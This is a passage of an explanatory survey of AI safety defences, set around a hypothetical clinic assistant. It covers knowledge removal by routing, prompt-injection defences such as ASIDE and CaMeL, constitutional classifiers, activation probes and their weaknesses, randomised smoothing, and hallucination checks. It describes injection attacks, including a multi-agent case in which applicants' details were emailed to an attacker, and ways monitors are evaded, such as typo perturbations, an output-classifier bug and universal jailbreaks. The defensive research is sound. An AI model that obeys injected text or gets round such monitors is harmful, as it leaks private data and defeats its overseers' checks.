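A developer might want to give trusted researchers the full model and everyone else the reduced one. SGTM's standard settings are poorly suited to this because the full model learned biology badly, with a penalty of 85% even before the deletion. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30% but made the deletion less thorough.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a large core and a small module for each restricted subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for private code. The operator can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data.

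When half of the labels were missing, the modules did better than filtering. On the switched-off subjects, the modular model performed only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered models matched one 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives post-training, which any chatbot needs.

The clinic cannot pretrain a model, but it could keep what its assistant learns from patient notes in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays frozen. In the same study, adapters worked about as well as modules when the labels were complete and only one adapter was active. Unloading the adapter would restore exactly the model the clinic had downloaded. Receptionists using the model without the adapter could not extract a patient note from its parameters, but clinical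 staff using the adapter still could.

Routing can also target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with two adapters, one of them removable. When software detects unintended behaviour, only the removable adapter learns from it, with its gradient doubled to keep the overall training pressure the same.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

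SGTM and the modular network both require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REX, which works on mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. These models contain a router, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones.

REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates most relative to ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the original ones. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text elsewhere. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

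Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models with the WMDP questions on hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. They also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
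| The same, then fine-tuned with the new experts put back and deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place, and RMU accounts for much of the remaining drop. But the deletion makes the result more durable, since all the REX models ended well below those treated with RMU alone.

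To get the best scores after fine-tuning, the developer has to restore the new experts for the fine-tuning and then delete them again. While restored, the experts absorb much of what would otherwise revive the hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and can't take this step, so the second-to-last row is the better guide to what happens after release. On two of the three models, harmless fine-tuning brought the score back to roughly where it had been before RMU, but in *Deep Ignorance* it did not restore what filtering had kept out.

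REX also removes some useful knowledge. On ten biology and health subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while its scores on other subjects differed by only one point. A clinic might reasonably prefer a model that retains the dangerous knowledge.

### Marking data inside the model

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, so the word "send" gets the same embedding whether a nurse typed it or it came from a referral letter. The model has to infer from context whether the word is part of an instruction or part of the data. Developers can put markers around the letter, but how reliably the model treats the marked text as data depends on training, and an attacker can write text that imitates the markers.

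Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave the same word two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. Their software splits a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the embedding's length, but it marks data tokens for the model from the first layer onwards. The model then needs fine-tuning to learn what the difference means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

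The researchers compared six models trained with ASIDE with versions that had the same training but used markers and a written explanation instead. On four tests of instructions hidden in data, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The models remained about as useful. The gains were uneven, and one of the older models, Llama 2 7B, became slightly more vulnerable on the last test. When the researchers gave hidden instructions the embeddings meant for genuine ones, a model trained with ASIDE followed them nearly twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself provides the protection.

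ASIDE lets the surrounding software decide which tokens to rotate, so text in a letter can't pass as an instruction by imitating a marker. The model can still obey text that it correctly classifies as data. ASIDE also requires knowing where every token came from, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, not long conversations.

### Letting untrusted text supply values but not actions

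CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, assumes that a model may obey hidden instructions and limits what happens when it does. It uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but never the untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. If a nurse asks the assistant to put the appointment from a referral letter in the calendar, the program might be:

```
letter = open_letter("latest")
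date = ask_quarantined_model("Find the appointment date", letter)
add_to_calendar(date)
```

The quarantined model reads the letter but has no tools. If the letter contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to email the patient's file to a stranger, the quarantined model may return a wrong date, but it cannot add an email step to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an attacker can change only the value stored in a variable.

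A wrong value can still do harm, for example if a legitimate email goes to the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's rules and blocks any action that breaks them, such as sending private data to an unauthorised address.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. This protection does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The second had the details summarised and put the summary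 into its request to the third, whose job was to send messages. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Their remedy is to pass instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In a test with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The remaining 0.2% matters because an attacker could repeatedly exploit the gap used in the job-applicant attack. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the most capable models.

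Hossain and colleagues attribute the insecurity of agents in general mainly to weak isolation of this kind. They also found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. But isolation does not stop every prompt injection. If a referral letter contains a hidden recommendation for a painkiller and the nurse asks for a summary, the quarantined model can include the recommendation. CaMeL has no action to block, because the harm is in the text the nurse reads.

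### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Image classifiers such as *LipNeXt* have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. For any two inputs x and x′, such a network f satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

where K is a fixed number. The limit for the whole network is at most the product of the limits for its layers, so a network in which every layer has a limit of 1 also has a limit of 1, however deep it is. Rotations are one example of such a layer, since they preserve distances.

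If the highest-scoring label leads the next by a gap g, no alteration smaller than g/(√2 · K) can change the answer. With a gap of 0.7 and a K of 1, the classifier is safe against any alteration shorter than about 0.5. This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the limit makes it harder for the network to separate similar images with different labels, which is one reason such networks are less accurate.

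The idea is less useful for chatbots because a limit on the size of a change is a poor fit for jailbreaks, as it is in adversarial training. Even a small change, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Whether architecture is a separate stage

Most of these designs need special training, and the experiments suggest that they should carry both the architecture and training labels. In the ASIDE comparison, both sets of models had the same training, so the rotation accounts for the difference between them. With REX, training determined which experts were worth deleting. Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 reduced its hazardous biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, but deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%.

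CaMeL is a clearer example of architecture as a separate stage, because it works with existing language models and needs no further training. The same is true of withholding an email tool. An operator can also use an architecture label to decide what to check. The clinic can confirm that an adapter is missing or that a program has no access to email, but it cannot confirm from a model's parameters that the model will always refuse.

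These defences work best when the developer can identify something to remove or block, such as a subject or a tool. Abuse is harder to isolate because it consists mostly of common words. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily. Memorised text is more promising, as Shilov and colleagues cite a method that confines the memorisation of particular examples to removable neurons.

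Hallucination has few architectural defences, because a model produces correct and incorrect doses by the same process and there is no separate part to delete. The clinic could have software copy doses from an approved table and block the language model from writing them, but the assistant then could not give a dose for any drug missing from the table.

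## Inference stage: classifiers, activation probes and randomised smoothing

The clinic could leave its assistant's parameters and architecture unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Suppose someone asks what dose of an opioid will make a patient addicted. An input classifier, usually a smaller language model trained for this job, scores the question. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends back a fixed refusal and the assistant never runs. Otherwise the assistant starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the reply as it grows. If that score gets too high, the software cuts the reply off and shows a refusal. These refusals come from outside the assistant, so they can still work after a jailbreak has got past the refusals the assistant learned in training. Some defences, such as SafeBeam, also steer the choice of tokens while the assistant is answering.

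One well-documented system of this kind protects Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Judging the question and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model wrote questions and answers on these subjects, and the researchers used them to train an input classifier and an output classifier. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

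Users read a reply as the model produces it, so the output classifier is trained to predict, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing exposed a weakness in this design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Each classifier judged only half of the conversation. An output classifier can't tell whether the reply "Yes, and nobody would notice" answers a harmless question about replacing butter with margarine or an alarming one about replacing a patient's tablets. An input classifier has to decide before there is a reply, so it can't tell whether a question about a toxin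 will lead to a textbook paragraph or to instructions for making it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the question first and then keeps scoring the reply in the context of the question. The existing input classifier did this well, so they didn't need a new kind of training. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now processed the replies too.

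Paid outside testers attacked this design and others. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as detailed if it earned at least half the marks that an unguarded model's answer would earn.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
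|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for judging whole exchanges is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled, because together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate. The comparison is still rough because the guarded models, the bounties and some of the questions changed between rounds.

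### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal, but it must miss few attacks, because the second classifier never receives the exchanges it lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

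Their first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%. The cascade uses about 2.3 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. A newer and better optimised second-stage model used 3 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Together these would reduce compute nearly 7-fold, but Cunningham and colleagues report 5.4, so the figures of a third and 10% must be approximate or the cascade must have some overhead.

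In the final system, the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about one-eighth of 0.43. Multiplying this eightfold reduction by the 5.4-fold reduction gives about 43, which explains the reported 40-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to the computation of one of the company's larger models.

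Anthropic ran the final system silently on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham's team rebuilt it. Most of the improvement probably came from better calibration, not from the cascade or the probe.

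In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the target questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

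### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a very small classifier that uses the activations the protected model has already computed. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. With two activations, a = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of harm is about 82%. The probe in Anthropic's system works the same way but uses the activations of every layer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

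Training the probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two conversations that open identically, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues got round this by weighting each token's loss:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

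where z is the probe's total before conversion to a probability. Tokens with high scores dominate the loss. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then rate the innocent opening as innocent at little cost, provided it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, any burst of suspicion is expensive. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm.

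On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the harmful replies, almost matching the separate second-stage classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made fairly different mistakes, which is why the final system combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For instance, if the probe score is +2 and the classifier score is −3, the combined score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the reply would go ahead.

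Google has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over a long document can miss one harmful passage among thousands of harmless words. Their alternative uses the highest token score instead of the average. They also built a cascade in which the probe decides clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and a large language model decides the uncertain 8%. The cascade made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much against adaptive attackers, who adjust their prompts until one works.

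More recent probes use context better. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, Reflection's open-weight model. It has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory of the conversation from token to token. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately so that the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then let a harmless answer through. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the same text. Both used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, although attackers in a replay can't change their approach after being blocked.

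### One fault repaired at three stages

Internal activations are rather easy to disturb by accident, although Anthropic argues that they are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used prompts from 29 public datasets to train a probe that detects malicious requests in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They then introduced about three small typing errors per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or omitting a full stop. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, detection of malicious ones fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

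The model usually interpreted the misspelt messages correctly. But a typing error rotates the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and less than 15% of this effect remains about ten tokens later. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the message, and several of the errors were close to that token.

David and colleagues repaired the fault in three ways:

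| Stage | Repair | Detection still lost to typing errors | Share of the original loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.0 points | – |
| Architecture | Read all the tokens of the message instead of the last one | 0.5 points or less | At least 96% |
| Training | Include typing errors in the probe's training examples | 3.7 points | About 70% |
| Inference | Add a fixed passage after the message and read the activations at its end | 0.6 points | 95% |

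The inference repair works because the disturbance fades quickly. The software adds about 30 tokens of neutral text, runs the probe on the activations at the end of that text, then discards the text and generates the reply from the original message. This check adds less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. Training on typing errors did worst, probably because it prepares the probe only for the kinds of error the developer thought of.

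The labels refer to stages in the probe's pipeline, but for the assistant all three repairs belong to the inference stage. The training repair changes only the probe's examples, so strictly it is a data-stage defence. The inference repair works only after retraining the probe to read from the new position.

Reading all the tokens is the best fix for a few errors near the end of a message, but it works less well when errors occur throughout. With a typing error in every second word, probes that could give more weight to the most informative tokens still lost nearly 4 points. A probe that averaged over the message lost almost 17 points, compared with 7 for the original probe. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over many tokens, so it may well be less fragile than the one in this study, but nobody has published the same test on it.

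Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' accuracy more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without typing errors.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, unlike classifiers and probes, comes with a proof of robustness, at least for images. It classifies many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who slightly alters the photograph shifts every copy, but the noise is so much larger than the alteration that only some of the votes can change.

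Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how many. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label. They prove that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the direction in which the attacker pushes. If that boundary lies at a distance R from the photograph, the share of copies on the winning side is

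p = Φ(R/σ)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. The attacker has to push the photograph the whole distance R before the share drops to one half. Solving for R gives

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

No alteration shorter than R can change the majority, whatever the classifier and whatever the method of attack. This is the certified radius.

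The photograph of the mole has 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The clinic's software makes 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 and classifies 90,500 of them as suspicious. The true proportion could be lower than this 90.5%, so the software uses a cautious lower limit of 90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, as in the attack on the linear classifier, makes an alteration of length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. The certificate would cover this alteration only if more than 97.7% of the noisy copies agreed, which they don't.

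More noise extends the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. These alterations are small, since a radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

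Certifying one ImageNet image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. A plain majority vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no certified radius. Researchers have since improved both speed and accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) extends denoised smoothing by training the classifier to cope with the denoising model's mistakes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

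Randomised smoothing is hard to apply to a chatbot's free text, because a hundred copies of a question may produce a hundred differently worded replies, with no majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, address this for models that take a picture and a question together. They use a second language model to label each reply as harmful or harmless, then take a vote on the labels. This certifies only the label, and only against changes to the picture. They also calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of copies would be enough, with little loss, but generating even a hundred replies to every question would take a lot of computation.

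Numerical noise can't be added directly to words, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides random tokens instead. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows 20 of them. Three altered tokens would be absent from about 51% of the copies, so if all the copies had originally voted the same way, those alterations could not overturn the majority. Four altered tokens would be absent from only 40%, so the guarantee covers at most three changed tokens, even with four-fifths of the prompt hidden.

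Cheng and colleagues state a looser condition that would certify an input even when altered tokens appear in most of the copies. Without further assumptions about the model, that can't be right, since the votes from all those copies could change. Their measured results don't depend on this condition. After fine-tuning a Llama 3 model to work with mostly hidden prompts, they cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. But a guarantee that holds only for a limited number of changed tokens doesn't cover a jailbreak that rewords the whole request.

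### Who runs the checks

All these defences depend on the model host's software, and a good classifier doesn't help if that software is faulty. During tests of the first constitutional classifiers, a bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to the bug.

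The operator also has to decide what happens when a check fails. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free software library that runs probes while a model generates text and can stop a reply before the next token. If a probe takes too long, the operator can have the library continue without it or block the request. A clinic might reasonably let the model answer questions about opening hours without the probe but block those about opioids.

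Because the clinic runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it can read the activations and install a probe, which it normally couldn't do with a rented model. But anyone else who downloads the model can leave the checks out. Beam's probe can stop attacks on a copy that Reflection hosts, but someone who runs Beam on their own machines has no reason to install it.

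## Inference stage: retrieval, uncertainty checks and leak filters

When a nurse asks for a child's dose of an uncommon drug, inference-stage defences can give the assistant a document to answer from, estimate how uncertain the assistant is, or compare its answer with a source. Classifiers that block dangerous requests do not help here, because the question is harmless and a wrong dose looks like a right one. Checks on the finished text can also stop the assistant from repeating a patient's notes.

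### Answering from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents at query time so that the model can answer from them. The clinic's software first builds an index. It splits the drug guidelines into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When the nurse asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

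similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ · ‖d‖)

Here q is the question and d is the passage. The software adds the best few passages to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them and cite one for each claim. The model then generates its answer as usual. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the aim as grounding answers in evidence beyond the training data. The clinic can also update a dose by replacing a file instead of retraining the model.

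*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much web search reduces hallucination. The researchers held three-turn conversations with leading models on four subjects and told them to cite sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the researchers instead counted answers that used packages or functions that do not exist.

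| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for one model and cut it by less than a third for the other. The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons. Both models now have successors, and newer models make fewer errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for example, reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

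Hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, averaged 64.8% on HalluHard without search. On FActScore, an older test of factual accuracy, OpenAI measured 3.7% for the same model without browsing and 1.0% with it. Older tests mostly cover well-documented subjects, while HalluHard requires detailed claims about obscure ones and penalises true statements with the wrong citation. The nurse's question about an uncommon drug is probably closer to those in HalluHard.

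### Errors that remain after retrieval

Most of the remaining errors are in how the model describes a source, not in which source it cites. On research papers, search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited sources still didn't support 29.5% of its claims. With search, the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking were 6.4% and 51.6%. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for a set of test questions but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when their answers were required to stay the same over time. Part of the problem is that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, and many papers are PDFs.

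*SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2026) lists several other causes. A passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer, as when a search for a child's dose finds only the adult one. Two documents can disagree. Models also tend to overlook passages in the middle of a long input. The survey cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in up to 33% of cases, despite their vendors' claims.

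A retrieved passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If a new guideline halves a dose, most of the pretraining text still gives the old dose, and the model may repeat that dose even when the new guideline is in its input. Errors can also persist through a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers.

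### New ways in and out

Retrieval can put text written by strangers into the model's input. An attacker who gets a document into the clinic's index, or onto a website the assistant searches, can hide instructions for the model in it (a prompt injection). Models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

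That leaves a failure rate of 0.21%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker it used in this test, so a different attacker might do better. Designs such as CaMeL can limit what the assistant does after a successful injection, but they can't guarantee that the text it shows the nurse is correct.

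The document store can also leak. If the clinic indexes referral letters along with its guidelines, a receptionist's question about appointment times might bring up another patient's letter, and the assistant might quote it. The software should search only the documents the user is allowed to open. Telling the model to be discreet is a weaker safeguard. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, cite a study in which two older models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, revealed private information in 39% and 57% of situations where people would not have.

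The index needs protection too, because someone who obtains the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct personal details from them. But retrieval also has a privacy advantage, because the clinic can stop the assistant from retrieving a letter by deleting it and its index entry, whereas a letter memorised in the parameters is much harder to remove.

### Asking the same question several times

A language model that lacks reliable information about a drug's dose will often give a different dose each time it answers. SelfCheckGPT (2023) uses this inconsistency to detect possible hallucinations. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the software generates a main answer by always choosing the most probable token, then generates several more by random sampling. It compares each sentence of the main answer with all the other answers, for instance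 by using another model to check for contradictions. Sentences with little support from the other answers get a high hallucination score.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement over the whole set of answers. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that differences in wording don't count. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers the nurse's question ten times:

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Number of answers |
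|---|---|---|
| 10 mg a day in two doses | "5 mg twice a day", "10 mg daily, split into two equal doses" | 6 |
| 15 mg a day in three doses | "5 mg three times a day" | 3 |
| 20 mg a day in two doses | "10 mg twice daily" | 1 |

With p as the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p · ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and about 2.30 if each meant something different. Without the grouping, ten wordings of a single dose would also score 2.30. The clinic would choose a threshold using questions with known answers. If the entropy was above that threshold, the assistant would abstain or refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

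A long reply can contain both true and false claims, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. The adapted method generates 25 new replies, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. A claim that all 25 replies contradict scores 0, the same as one that they all support, so the software should also record which group the replies fall into.

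Detection results vary widely. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four small open-weight models with trivia and science questions. For errors that changed from one answer to the next, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.60 and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58. BEACON's method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, scored 0.82 in its best run.

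These methods need no extra training data or access to the model's parameters (*HalluScan*, 2026), so they also work on a rented model. But they take a lot of computation, because drawing ten samples means generating ten more answers to every question and comparing them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the same accuracy, which would reduce ten samples to about six. Software can also use disagreement between answers to decide when to search. One system in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* retrieves documents only if answers differ across languages or models.

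### Errors that repeat

If the assistant gives the same wrong dose ten times, the semantic entropy is 0. Tan and colleagues call this a self-consistent error, which they defined as one where the model's main answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, mostly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That result follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors with no disagreement. Correct answers vary a little, so the method rates many of them as less reliable than these errors. The results for other detectors are more informative, because probes trained on the model's activations also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probe's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations therefore contain some sign of a repeated error,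 but a weaker one than for other errors.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer of these errors. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of mistakes. Tan and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one.

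A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. This raised detection of Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method takes one pass through the second model instead of 15 new answers.

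### Checking one claim at a time

The assistant's software can also check an answer against outside sources, in the way that Fan and colleagues' system for grading HalluHard does. In that system, a language model splits the answer into separate claims and writes a search query for each. The system runs up to five rounds of searches, opens the most promising pages and PDF files, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. A model then judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

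Opening the full documents brought the newer system closer to human judgement than SAFE, an earlier system that used only the short extracts search engines display. The newer system agreed with human reviewers on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. They took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers. For ten answers, the software needed about 11 cents' worth of searches, plus the larger cost of running the judging model, but this is still a lot of work to add to every answer in a busy clinic.

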